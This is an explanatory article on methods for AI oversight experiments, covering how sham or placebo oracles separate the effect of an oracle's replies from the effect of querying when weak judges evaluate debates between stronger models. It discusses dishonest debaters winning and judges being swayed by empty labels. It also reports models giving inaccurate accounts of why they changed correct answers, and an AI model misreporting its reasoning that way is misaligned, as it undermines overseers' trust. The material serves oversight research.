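# Sham and placebo oracles in AI oversight experiments

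## Why comparing a judge with and without an oracle is not enough

Developers train and check AI systems largely by having a person or another model judge whether their answers are right. This works as long as the judge can tell. Researchers in scalable oversight study how a judge can keep giving accurate verdicts on systems that know more or reason better than the judge does. In many experiments, they have a deliberately weak judge evaluate stronger models on questions whose correct answers they already know, and count the wrong verdicts.

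Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced in 2018, is one of the field's main proposals. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and the judge reads the exchange and picks one. The hope is that each debater will expose the flaws in the other's case, making honesty the best way to win. In most experiments one debater defends the correct answer and the other a wrong one, so judge error (the share of wrong verdicts) equals the dishonest debater's win rate.

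A judge who sees only the arguments cannot check a factual claim. Some experiments therefore add an oracle, a source that the judge may query about facts it cannot see and that the experiment treats as trustworthy. The query budget is the number of queries the judge may make before its verdict. Budgets are kept small because in real use every check would take somebody's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a related measure for debate itself, query complexity, as the minimum number of bits a verifier must inspect to decide a debate correctly. These queries go to the debate transcript rather than an outside source, but both measures treat access to evidence as scarce. The definition assumes that a query adds to the count and returns a result but has no other effect on the verifier. That is a fair assumption about a mathematical object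 and a much riskier one about a language model or a person.

A sham oracle, or placebo oracle, keeps the form of the exchange but removes the usable information from the replies. Experimenters need one because a judge with an ordinary oracle differs from a judge without one in two ways: it takes part in an exchange, and it can receive usable information.

### A debate with one query

In an invented example, a document describes a small island whose only school has closed, and the debate is about why. According to the document, the council voted in the spring to close the school because enrolment had fallen to nine pupils. In the autumn, a ferry strike kept the teachers on the mainland for six weeks. The honest debater argues that the school closed because of falling enrolment, while the dishonest debater blames the strike, dwells on the teachers' six-week absence and leaves out the council's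 vote. The judge has never seen the document.

With no oracle, the judge sides with the honest debater, reasoning that a six-week strike is a poor explanation for a permanent closure. With an oracle, the same judge sees the same transcript and can make one query. It asks whether the text supports the claim that a strike kept the teachers away for six weeks, and the oracle correctly answers "yes". The judge then wrongly decides that the strike caused the closure.

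The oracle's reply may have caused the wrong verdict, if the judge took a true fact about the strike as support for a conclusion that the fact does not establish. Or the act of asking may have caused it. To use its query, the judge had to single out one claim. It chose the dishonest debater's, and reached its verdict with that claim freshly restated in front of it. If asking was the cause, an uninformative reply would have led to the same wrong verdict. Experimenters can test this by sending such a reply in many debates, since a language model's verdict can also change between two runs by chance.

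Running more debates with only the original two arms (experimental conditions) does not separate the effect of the oracle's replies from the effect of the procedure for getting them. Suppose judge error is 4% without the oracle and 9% with it, a rise of five percentage points. If the two effects add, the rise could come entirely from the replies or entirely from the procedure. It could also come from a procedure that adds eight points and replies that remove three. In that last case, an experimenter who blamed the replies would have the direction of their effect wrong and might throw out a good oracle. A fall in error is just as ambiguous, because having to stop and pick out the decisive claim may help the judge whatever the oracle replies.

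*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* reports a small independent experiment. Its author wrote descriptions of three fictional worlds with the help of a language model, generated 106 questions about them, and had two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open model, debate each question three times. The debaters could read the descriptions. The judge could only ask another copy of the model whether the text supported a given assertion, and the reply was "yes", "no" or "not addressed". With a budget of two queries, error rose from 1.9% to 9.4% for a judge the same size as the debaters, and from 18.6% to 26.1% for a much smaller one. The experiment compared each judge only with the same judge at other query budgets, including zero.

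To explain the rise, the author read the debates that a judge had got right with no queries and wrong with some. Two patterns covered most of them. In one, the oracle wrongly contradicted a true statement by the honest debater. In the other, it confirmed something true but irrelevant from the dishonest debater, much as in the island example. Both patterns suggest that the oracle's reply caused the error. But a transcript shows only the reply the judge received and the verdict that followed, not the verdict the judge would have given after an empty reply. Comparing query budgets does not isolate the effect of the reply either, because five queries give the judge more turns than one as well as more facts. *Testing failure modes of debate-style AI control schemes*, a follow-up project's page on the grant-funding site Manifund, reports that an audit then found two serious bugs in the code between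 judge and oracle, and that the team withdrew its conclusions about the mechanism.

### What a third arm adds

Medicine has the same problem. A patient who takes a pill receives both a drug and the experience of being treated, so many drug trials give the comparison group a placebo, a pill that looks the same but lacks the drug. Surgery is a closer parallel to an oracle exchange because so much procedure surrounds the step that is supposed to work. In sham or placebo surgery, the surgeon performs the operation but omits that step.

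Beard, Rees and colleagues (2018), in *Arthroscopic subacromial decompression for subacromial shoulder pain (CSAW)*, randomly assigned 313 patients with persistent shoulder pain to three groups. The first had decompression, a common keyhole operation that removes a spur of bone and some soft tissue. The second had a keyhole inspection under the same general anaesthetic, with an extra skin cut to imitate the real operation, but the surgeon removed nothing. The third had no treatment beyond a check-up appointment. Patients in the two surgical groups did not know which operation they had received.

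At six months, the mean scores for pain and function, on a scale from 0 to 48 where higher is better, were 32.7 after decompression, 34.2 after placebo surgery and 29.4 with no treatment. After statistical adjustment, scores were 2.8 points higher with decompression than with no treatment (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2) and 4.2 points higher with placebo surgery than with no treatment (1.8 to 6.6). They were also 1.3 points higher with placebo surgery than with decompression, but the interval for that difference includes zero.

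Beard and colleagues compared decompression with both placebo surgery and no treatment. They found that removing the bone added no detectable benefit, and that patients who had either operation did somewhat better than those who had none, though by less than the 4.5 points that the trial had set as a worthwhile difference. Without the placebo arm, the trial would have shown a statistically significant benefit from decompression, and surgeons would have credited the removal of bone. If the trial had instead left out the no-treatment arm, it would have shown no difference between the two operations, and nobody could have told whether both helped or neither did.

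The comparison of placebo surgery with no treatment is the more confounded of the two. Patients in the untreated group knew they were untreated, and may have reported worse shoulders because of it. The surgical groups also received physiotherapy afterwards. At six months, 42% of the placebo group had still not had their assigned operation. So the 4.2-point difference measures the combined effect of anaesthetic, attention, expectation, exercises, and the inspection and rinsing of the joint, which the placebo operation shared with the real one.

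In a debate experiment, the real oracle corresponds to decompression surgery, the sham oracle to the placebo operation, and debate without an oracle to no treatment. Comparisons with the no-oracle arm are still hard to interpret, because a judge with no oracle gets different instructions and a shorter session, and these differences can't be hidden from it. As in the surgical trial, the experimenter must decide how much of the real treatment the sham should keep. One advantage over the surgical trial is that the same model can judge the same recorded debate in every arm with no memory of the others, whereas a patient can't undergo each treatment afresh.

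### The usual baselines

Debate experiments have always had controls, but researchers chose them to test whether debate helps a weak judge at all. The standard set appears in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a large Google DeepMind study with nine question-answering tasks and language models as judges. On some tasks the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, while on others the debaters and the judge had the same information and differed, if at all, in ability.

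The simplest baseline is the judge alone, who sees the question and two possible answers but gets no help. It controls for what the judge already knows or can guess. The difference between this arm and debate measures the combined effect of everything a debate adds (arguments, facts and extra reading). Neither arm involves querying.

A second baseline gives the judge the article itself. This full-document arm shows how low error can go when the judge has all the facts, and any remaining error comes from the judge's own reading and reasoning. Kenton and colleagues found that every judge they tried did best in this arm, ahead of debate. The arm differs from an oracle with an unlimited budget because the judge reads a text from start to finish and never has to decide what to ask. Procedure can affect error even when the judge has all the facts. Maiorino, who ran the last phase of the follow-up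 project with the original experimenter, reports that judges in that phase erred on 0.59% of questions with the document alone and on 2.41% with the document and the debate together. Part of that gap must come from a dishonest debater arguing its case, and the figures are self-reported, from an experiment whose full write-up is not yet public.

Consultancy, the third baseline, removes the opponent. A single AI argues for an answer chosen by the experimenter, which is correct half of the time, and the judge questions the AI before deciding. Comparing debate with consultancy controls for the presence of a capable adviser, so the remaining difference is that debate has two advisers arguing against each other. Kenton and colleagues found debate better than consultancy on every task, but they also called consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer so often. In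 one earlier study, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that did so whether or not the consultant was right would score 50%, the same as guessing. Researchers still rely on the comparison. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) reports that human judges did ten points better with debate than with consultancy on claims about COVID-19, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate improved on consultancy when the judge was capable enough.

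Of the three, consultancy looks most like a control for querying, since the judge asks questions and receives replies. But the replies are an advocate's arguments, which the judge has to weigh in a way that it would not weigh a trusted "yes". Kenton and colleagues cut consultancy and debate from three rounds to one and saw no significant change in accuracy. This is some evidence against a large effect of length alone, but it is weak evidence about oracles because removing rounds also removed the arguments in them.

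On the tasks with an article in their study, a program checked each passage a debater quoted and marked it verified or unverified. The judge thus received trusted information without asking for it, the reverse of a sham oracle. They also left out interactive debate, in which the judge questions the debaters, because an earlier study had found no gain from it, so the judge never asked anything in their debate arms.

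Kenton and colleagues found signs that procedure alone can lower a judge's accuracy. On tasks without an article, when the judge was the same model as the debaters, it did worse after a debate than when it answered the question directly. They suspect that developers tune models mostly on direct questions, so judging debates is unfamiliar to them. Querying an oracle while judging is probably even less familiar.

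The table sets the arms side by side, leaving aside the automatic check on quotations.

| Arm | Arguments the judge sees | Facts from a trusted source | Judge asks and gets replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | none | none | no |
| Judge with the source text | none | all | no |
| Consultancy | one side | none | yes, from an advocate |
| Debate, no oracle | both sides | none | no |
| Debate, real oracle | both sides | a few | yes |
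| Debate, sham oracle | both sides | none | yes |

Debate with a real oracle differs from the sham arm in only one column, but from debate without an oracle in two and from every other standard baseline in at least two. The follow-up team added a sham arm in 2026, with the bugs fixed, and reported on Manifund that a few real queries raised judge error by 3.4 percentage points, while placebo turns raised it by 1.6.

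## What an oracle exchange does to a judge besides inform it

If the placebo turns in the 2026 debate experiment carried no usable facts, the 1.6-point rise in error that accompanied them must have come from something else or from chance. A judge-side effect is a change in verdicts caused by taking part in the exchange, regardless of what information the answers carry. Several things could produce such an effect, and they may push verdicts in different directions.

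Querying an oracle lengthens the judge's transcript, interrupts its reading of the debate and gives it another occasion to think before its verdict. The judge also has to choose a question, and may then treat that question as the one that matters. It may stop checking anything that has been through a trusted source, and it may become more or less ready to accept an answer. In experiments without an oracle, researchers have measured something close to the effects of a longer transcript, another occasion to think and labeling a source as trusted, as well as shifts in readiness to accept an answer. The effects of interruption and of the judge's commitment to its own question are conjectures.

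### A longer transcript and a second look

Extra text could raise error by separating the arguments from the verdict. In the island example, the judge might give less weight to the honest debater's point about falling enrolment after reading several lines of query and reply. But error falls if the judge instead gives less weight to the dishonest debater's account of the ferry strike.

A judge that reconsiders its verdict may notice a mistake or abandon a correct answer. Which happens more often depends largely on how accurate the judge already was. If it was right 95% of the time, it has few mistakes to fix and many correct verdicts that it could change for the worse.

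Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, measured how often language models change their answers without new information. They gave six small open models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) questions from seven sets of exam and reasoning problems, inserted some text after the first answer, and asked again. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random variation between runs could not explain a change. After a simple request to double-check, 10.3% of the initially correct answers became wrong, compared with 19.7% after six neutral reminders, beginning with "Please review the question carefully". Of the initially wrong answers, 7.6% became right after the single request and 9.6% after the six reminders.

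At those rates, any reasonably good judge would become less accurate overall. Suppose a model starts with 80 right answers out of 100. The request to double-check would make it change about eight of them to wrong answers and correct one or two of the other 20, so its error rate would rise from 20% to nearly 27%. The six reminders would raise it to about 34%. The request would improve accuracy only for a model that started with fewer than about 42% of its answers right. This calculation assumes that the rates don't depend on the model's initial accuracy, which is doubtful, but both judges in *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* were well above 42% before they made any queries.

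The gap between one request and six reminders may not be due to length, because several reminders also give the model more encouragement to reconsider. The gap was smaller, 11.3% against 7.5%, in a part of the study that used two of the models and two of the question sets.

Another of Hu and Qu's controls comes closer to a sham oracle's reply. They inserted six statements naming a nonexistent option as the answer, such as "E" in a question with options A to D. These statements have the form of an answer but can't point the model to any available option. After reading them, the models abandoned 15.2% of their correct answers, which is between the rates for the single request and the six reminders. This result gives no sign that an empty answer does more harm than neutral text of similar length.

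Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to oracles. First, the models had already answered when the new text arrived, whereas a judge with an oracle usually gives one verdict, after its queries, and has no recorded answer to abandon. Second, the models answered at once, without writing out any reasoning, so the experiment measured the effect of being asked again more than any effect of reconsidering. A judge that reasons at length between its query and its verdict might do better or worse.

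Some evidence suggests that extra text matters little to stronger judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared full debates with versions that stopped after the opening statements. For the three pairs of models in which debate helped the judge, the two versions led to the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. As in Kenton and colleagues' study, shortening the debates removed arguments as well as length. The effects of the two could in principle have cancelled out, but it would be an odd coincidence for that to happen in all three pairs.

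### New turns and the judge's own question

An exchange with an oracle also interrupts the judge's task, which may affect the verdict even if the reply contains no information. The judge reads two cases and starts to compare them, then has to stop, write a query in the required format, read the reply and return to the comparison. It may lose track of how one debater answered the other. But if the dishonest debater spoke last, the interruption may weaken the advantage of having the last word.

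The effect of interruption is easy to confuse with the effect of length because a new turn always adds text. An experimenter could separate the two effects by putting the same words into a single message, with no break for the judge to respond.

The available evidence that extra turns lead people to wrong answers is only a correlation. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed conversations from a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people consulted a language model before answering difficult multiple-choice questions. On a test of factual knowledge, people who ended with the right answer took 4.52 turns on average, while those who ended with a wrong one took 5.60. Each additional turn was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. But people presumably ask more when a question is hard or when the model's first reply makes no sense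 to them, and that alone could produce the pattern. Recchia and colleagues found no such relation on a second task, where people had five minutes to answer questions about a long story. They read the first result as a sign that people answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

A more specific possibility is that the judge becomes committed to its own question. After using its only query on one claim, a judge may assume that claim decides the whole debate, as the judge in the island example may have done with the ferry strike.

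A better question could instead reduce the judge's error. Suppose the judge had asked whether anyone decided to close the school before the strike began. To write that query, it would have had to notice that the dishonest debater gave no account of a decision, and it might have reached the right verdict without reading the reply. Commitment would then lower error for judges who can pick the decisive claim and raise it for judges who pick whichever claim the last speaker stressed.

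In preliminary runs with one of their larger models, Elasky and colleagues let the judge question the debaters between rounds and found no significant effect on accuracy. Those runs did not separate the effect of asking from the effect of the answers, which came from debaters arguing for a side. To isolate the effect of commitment, an experimenter would have to let some judges choose a question and give other judges the same question and reply for the same debate. Any difference in verdicts between the two groups would then come from having chosen the question.

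### Deference to anything labelled as checked

Experimenters usually tell the judge that the oracle is reliable, which may make the judge less careful. It may give extra weight to a claim that has gone to the oracle, even if the reply neither confirmed nor denied it, or it may stop working through the arguments because it treats checking as the oracle's job. Both would raise error if the claim is false or irrelevant. Deferring to the oracle could also lower error, for instance if the judge tends to invent objections to sound arguments but stops once a trusted source is involved.

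In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether placebo labels, which look credible but carry no information about quality, can change a model's verdict. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each judged 1,000 pairs of summaries, first without labels and then with them. In most of the tests, the two summaries were paraphrases written by the same model. The table shows how often each judge chose the first summary when asked for a direct verdict. The judges could have declared a tie but never did.

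| Judge | First summary chosen, no labels | First summary chosen, placebo labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 920 |

These shifts are very large, and four of the five judges moved the same way. But the judges may not have been deferring to what the labels meant. In other runs, Tapwal and colleagues labelled the summaries by the kind of system that had supposedly written them, then swapped the labels. Mistral and Zephyr chose the same summary in all 1,000 pairs both times. The presence of labels seems to have mattered more than their wording.

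The study also reports no confidence intervals, and it measures changes in choice rather than error, because neither of two near-equivalent summaries is the right answer. When two identical texts carried different labels, the judges declared a tie at least 976 times in 1,000. So labels seem to sway close decisions but have little effect when the judge can see that the texts are the same. In a debate, where one side is right, a label would probably have the most effect when the judge finds the two cases hard to tell apart.

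Tapwal and colleagues tested a defence in which the judge first writes notes with supporting quotations, then scores the summaries from the notes alone. Placebo labels hardly changed the judges' verdicts under this procedure. But these judges declared a tie in more than 800 of 1,000 pairs with or without labels, which left little room for a shift to appear.

Hu and Qu's experiment also used labels, but attached them to a specific wrong answer. When the models saw the wrong answer six times with no indication of who was speaking, they gave up 66.5% of their correct answers. This is not a judge-side effect in the sense used here, because the text conveyed information, though it was false. Presenting the same answer as the view of a panel of expert professors raised the figure to 79.4%, while attributing it to numbered people lowered it to 57.4%. When the researchers hid the answer options from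 two of the models, the expert panel added only 2.1 points. In a separate comparison that changed only a short label in front of the wrong answer, the rate was 98.9% with "a retrieved reference" and 52.0% with "unrelated random string", but it was already 97.0% with no label.

These results indicate that a label suggesting evidence can change how much weight a model gives a statement. They do not establish what the label does when the statement is empty, as it is with a sham oracle. They also give a reason to distrust the judge's own account. Hu and Qu asked models why they had changed a correct answer after reading the unattributed text. The models cited the substance of the question in 95% of the explanations and described themselves as having reconsidered in only 1.4%. Anyone who looks for judge-side effects in the judge's stated reasons will probably miss most of them.

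Elasky and colleagues studied judges' behaviour rather than their preferences. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem and a second model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. The researchers compared this with a form of consultancy in which the proposer defends its own solution. They then reviewed transcripts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself or only summarised what it was told. The table shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

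| Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate, opening statements only | Full debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, logic | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

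The first three judges kept checking when a critic was present, and debate improved their verdicts. The last two checked much less, and debate made no measurable difference to their scores. Their critics were about as good as they were at telling right solutions from wrong ones. A judge that stops checking and copies a critic of equal ability should score about the same as before, so the critic's information may have made up for a real loss of effort. For the programming problems, only about 20 transcripts were reviewed for each type of outcome, and the judges' habits may reflect their general weakness more than anything specific to critics.

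If an oracle affects a weak judge the way a critic does, a sham oracle should do visible harm, because the judge would give up its own checking and get nothing in return. This is only a prediction, because a critic supplies arguments and an oracle supplies verdicts on facts, so the effect may not carry over. If it does, judge-side effects should also be larger in weaker judges.

People can drift towards a system's answer while trying to check it. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They gave their confidence in each option, saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received research suggestions written by GPT-4. In both groups,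 people became more confident in GPT-4's answer during the research, even when it was wrong. Final accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, a difference well within chance. Accepting GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%.

Some participants said they had found nothing against the answer and took this as support for it. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". A judge could treat an oracle's empty reply the same way, reading "not addressed" as "not refuted".

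The experiment can't show that the act of checking caused the added confidence. Every participant did the research, so no comparison group waited 20 minutes and then rated its confidence again. The web pages that participants found also contained real information, some of which supported individual claims in a wrong answer. The study is evidence that checking can make people more confident in a mistake, but it doesn't show how much of this would happen if they had nothing to read.

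### Discrimination and readiness to reject

On average, the research in that experiment moved people's confidence towards the correct options. But three quarters of GPT-4's answers were correct, so anyone who grew more confident in GPT-4 would have improved on average without getting better at spotting its mistakes. The participants did a little better than that, because they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. The same ambiguity affects any judge that accepts or rejects answers one at a time, because its results depend on both its discrimination and its readiness to reject. Discrimination is the judge's ability to treat correct and wrong answers differently. Readiness to reject is how often it rejects answers, whether or not they are correct.

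An oracle exchange could make a judge more or less willing to accept answers even if it conveys no information. The judge may reject more answers, right and wrong alike, because being invited to check claims makes it suspicious, or accept more because the presence of a trusted source reassures it. The effect on the error rate depends on the mix of answers, since extra suspicion reduces errors when most answers are wrong and increases them when most are right.

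Informedness, also called Youden's J, is a measure designed to take that mix out of the score. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the true-negative rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Then

J = true-positive rate + true-negative rate − 1.

A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that accepts a fixed share of answers regardless of correctness always scores 0, because raising its true-positive rate lowers its true-negative rate by the same amount. A judge that accepts everything, for example, has a true-positive rate of 1 and a true-negative rate of 0. Judges that reject everything or toss a coin also score 0.

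For example, a judge might accept 70% of correct answers and reject 80% of wrong ones. After an exchange with a sham oracle, it is more lenient, accepting 90% of correct answers but rejecting only 60% of wrong ones. The table gives its accuracy on two sets of 100 answers.

| Arm | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | J | Accuracy with 80 correct answers | Accuracy with 20 correct answers |
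| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No oracle | 70% | 80% | 0.50 | 72% | 78% |
| Sham oracle | 90% | 60% | 0.50 | 84% | 66% |

On the first set, the judge now accepts 16 correct answers and four wrong ones that it used to reject, so accuracy rises by 12 points. On the second set, the same change in the judge lowers accuracy by 12 points. J is 0.50 throughout. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy on the first set would conclude that an oracle that provided no information had made the judge better.

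Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, used J to score models that vet an AI agent's planned actions. They found that J peaked for all six judges when they reviewed one or two actions at a time, because longer stretches made them reject more good plans along with the bad. J can fall even if a judge's underlying ability has not changed. A judge strict enough to reject everything has a J of 0, however well it could have ranked the answers from best to worst. A change in J therefore shows that the verdicts have become more or less informative, but not whether the judge's ability changed or only its threshold for rejection.

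Elasky and colleagues used a different measure, macro-F1, for a similar reason. They had noticed that consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree with the proposer, which can raise a judge's accuracy when most proposals are right. The F1 score for the verdict "correct" combines the share of answers judged correct that are correct with the share of correct answers that are judged correct. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "incorrect", weighting the two equally.

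Macro-F1 penalises a judge that always gives the same verdict, but it can change even when the judge's discrimination does not. Suppose half the answers are correct and two judges guess at random. One that accepts half of them has an expected macro-F1 of about 0.50, and one that accepts 90% has about 0.40, though J is 0 for both. Macro-F1 can therefore rise just because a judge's verdicts have become more evenly split. In the three pairs where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues report that false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10 points while false rejections stayed roughly level. If the judges had only become less willing to accept answers, false rejections would have risen, so the improvement looks like better discrimination.

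Two-sided debates are simpler in this respect, because an experimenter can have the honest debater speak first in exactly half of them. If "the first speaker is right" counts as the positive verdict, accuracy then equals (1 + J)/2, so it can rise only if J rises.

Balancing the order doesn't remove a judge's bias for or against the debater it queried, because the judge chooses whose claim to query. If a judge mostly queries the dishonest debater, error will rise if it reads an empty reply as "not refuted" and fall if it reads the reply as a failure to confirm. Experimenters can look for this bias by recording whose claim each query concerned and calculating error separately for the two groups of debates. This is only a first check, since judges may query the dishonest debater more often in debates that were harder from the start.

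## Kinds of sham oracle and what each one holds fixed

A sham oracle can give the same reply to every query, such as "not addressed", answer yes or no at random, give a genuine answer to another question, or give a deliberately false answer. The experimenter has to choose the wording of an empty reply, which affects whether a judge takes it as support or as a failure to confirm.

A reply carries no usable information about a claim if the oracle is equally likely to give it whether or not the document supports the claim. A constant reply, a coin toss, and an answer taken from an unrelated question all meet this condition. A deliberately false answer fails as a sham because it depends on the truth as strictly as a correct answer does.

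In the island debate, the judge used its query to check the dishonest debater's claim about the ferry strike. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* prescribed a form for its judges' queries, and in that form this one would read: "Is the assertion that a ferry strike kept the teachers away for six weeks supported by the text?" The table shows how each oracle might reply, first with only a verdict and then with a reason added. The borrowed answer comes from an unrelated debate about a lighthouse.

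| Oracle | Bare verdict | Verdict with a reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | Yes | Yes. A ferry strike kept the teachers on the mainland for six weeks. |
| Constant reply | Not addressed | Not addressed. The text neither supports nor contradicts this. |
| Random yes or no | Yes or no, by coin toss | Yes. The text supports this. (Or: No. The text contradicts this.) |
| Borrowed answer | No | No. The keeper retired before the lamp failed. |
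| False answer | No | No. The ferries ran normally all autumn. |

A single bare verdict is not enough to identify the oracle that produced it. The coin may land on the correct answer, and here the borrowed "no" happens to match the lie. The oracles differ in the rule that generates their replies, so their effects can be distinguished only over many debates.

### What each reply keeps and removes

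An experimenter who replaces the oracle's answers needs to know what else changes with them. *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, how AI agents use records of past results, and specifies what stays the same under each change to the records. One test swapped the scores between actions, and another moved each action to a new position together with its score. Swapping the scores changed the models' decisions, but moving the intact pairs did not, so the models were following the scores and not the order.

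The next table applies the same approach to oracle replies. Its entries follow from the rules that generate the replies, not from measurements.

| | Constant reply | Random yes or no | Borrowed answer | False answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of turns | Same up to the first reply | Same up to the first reply | Same up to the first reply | Same up to the first reply |
| Length | Same for bare verdicts | Same for bare verdicts | Same on average | Same if the experimenter matches it |
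| Wording | A real reply, but always the same one | Real "yes" and "no", never "not addressed" | Same | Same for bare verdicts, invented reasons |
| Share of yes answers | None | Half | Same on average | Reversed |
| Apparent relevance | Fits any query, but vaguely | Fits any query | Fits as a bare verdict, not with a reason | Fits |
| What it removes | The link between claim and reply, and all variety | The link between claim and reply | The link between claim and reply | Nothing: it reverses the link |

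When the oracle's replies are bare verdicts, borrowing an answer amounts to a weighted random draw. If the real oracle replies "yes" to 60% of queries, "no" to 25% and "not addressed" to 15%, the borrowed replies will have about the same mix. A fair coin gives 50% "yes" and never "not addressed", and that difference alone might affect verdicts.

When replies come with reasons, a judge can tell if one was borrowed from another query, because a question about ferries gets an answer about a lighthouse. The experimenter could borrow from another query about the same island, but that answer may contain facts that help the judge. Borrowed text is easier to use where all the cases look alike. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), for example, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues gave AI judges explanations written for other weeks' energy forecasts.

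Neurofeedback researchers have faced this choice for longer. They show participants a live signal from their own brains so that the participants can learn to control it. The control group needs a signal that looks live but isn't theirs. *The Potential of Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy-Based Neurofeedback*, a systematic review, found nine studies with a sham signal. Five generated the signal artificially, and four replayed another participant's, which is called yoking. The review recommends using several control conditions where possible.

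*A protocol for MIndfulness-based Neurofeedback to augment DBT psychotherapy* gives the argument for yoking. Each control participant watches another person's signal and so sees as much apparent success as that person, which matters because apparent success can raise motivation and expectations. The nearest equivalent in an oracle experiment is the share of "yes" replies. A judge that keeps receiving "yes" may grow more confident in its own reading of the debate, regardless of what it asked.

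Yoked replies can still leak information. *Activity or connectivity?*, a neurofeedback trial in Huntington's disease, reports a very low correlation between each control participant's own brain signal and the borrowed one. An oracle experimenter can run a similar check by comparing each borrowed reply with the one the real oracle would have given. With the mix above, the two will match by chance in 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 44.5% of cases, so a much higher match rate would point to a leak.

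Matching the replies too carefully can cause such a leak. Suppose the real oracle says "yes" to 80% of queries about honest debaters' claims and 40% of queries about dishonest debaters' claims. If the experimenter borrows replies for honest claims only from other honest claims, the sham keeps that difference, and "yes" still favours the honest side. Shuffling the real replies among one judge's own queries can also leak information, because shuffling changes nothing if every reply was "yes". Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) note a similar limit in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, where the reshuffled feedback still showed the model roughly how much progress it had made.

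### Why a false answer is not a sham

If an oracle answers every yes-or-no query falsely, a judge who realises this can reverse the replies and learn as much as from an honest oracle, while a judge who doesn't is misinformed. The false-answer arm therefore tests how far false answers that the judge trusts can outweigh the debaters' arguments, rather than the effect of the exchange by itself.

Hu and Qu's models gave up most of their correct answers after repeated statements of a wrong one. They were about as easy to sway toward the correct answer, correcting 63.1% of their wrong answers when the statements gave the right one. A false answer likewise pushes the judge toward a particular answer.

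Using false answers as the baseline can reverse an experiment's conclusion. Suppose judge error is 4% without an oracle, 6% with a constant reply, 7% with the real oracle and 20% with the false one. The real answers raise error by one percentage point compared with the constant reply, but they seem to lower it by 13 points compared with the false answers, only because the false answers raised error so much.

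Random replies share some of this problem. When the text either supports or contradicts the claim, a fair coin is equally likely to give the true answer or the false one. With one query allowed, expected error in the coin-toss arm is therefore halfway between the error after true answers and the error after false ones. In the example, that is 13.5%, compared with 6% for the constant reply. Neither sham carries any information, but the real oracle appears to raise error by one percentage point when compared with the constant reply and to lower it by 6.5 points when compared with the coin toss.

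This is an argument against using a coin toss as the only sham when judges trust the oracle. It rests on arithmetic and an invented example, not on an experiment that compared the two. A false-answer arm can still serve as a check alongside a proper sham. If judges make the same errors after true and false replies, they are probably ignoring the replies, and there will be little difference between the results with real and sham oracles, however good the real oracle is.

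### What an uninformative reply costs a judge who believes it

A judge that ignored empty replies would lose nothing by them. One that believes them may change its verdict for no good reason, and such changes usually increase error. Let *e* be the judge's error before the exchange, and suppose that the exchange flips a share *f* of its verdicts regardless of whether they were right. Of the wrong verdicts, *e*(1 − *f*) stay wrong. Of the right ones, (1 − *e*)*f* become wrong. The new error is

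*e*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *e*)*f* = *e* + *f*(1 − 2*e*).

With *e* = 20% and *f* = 5%, error rises to 23%. In 1,000 debates, the judge starts with 800 right verdicts and 200 wrong ones. The exchange makes 40 of the right verdicts wrong and corrects 10 of the wrong ones, which adds 30 errors.

The same *f* costs an accurate judge more because it has more right verdicts to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct by accident.

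| Error before the exchange | Error after, with *f* = 5% | Rise in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 6.8% | 4.8 |
| 20% | 23.0% | 3.0 |
| 40% | 41.0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.0 |

Belief alone is enough to produce these flips. Suppose that in one debate out of ten, the judge lets a coin-toss reply decide its verdict, siding with the debater it asked about after a "yes" and against that debater after a "no". Whatever the judge would otherwise have decided, those verdicts are right half of the time. Half of them also differ from its original verdicts, so *f* is 5%.

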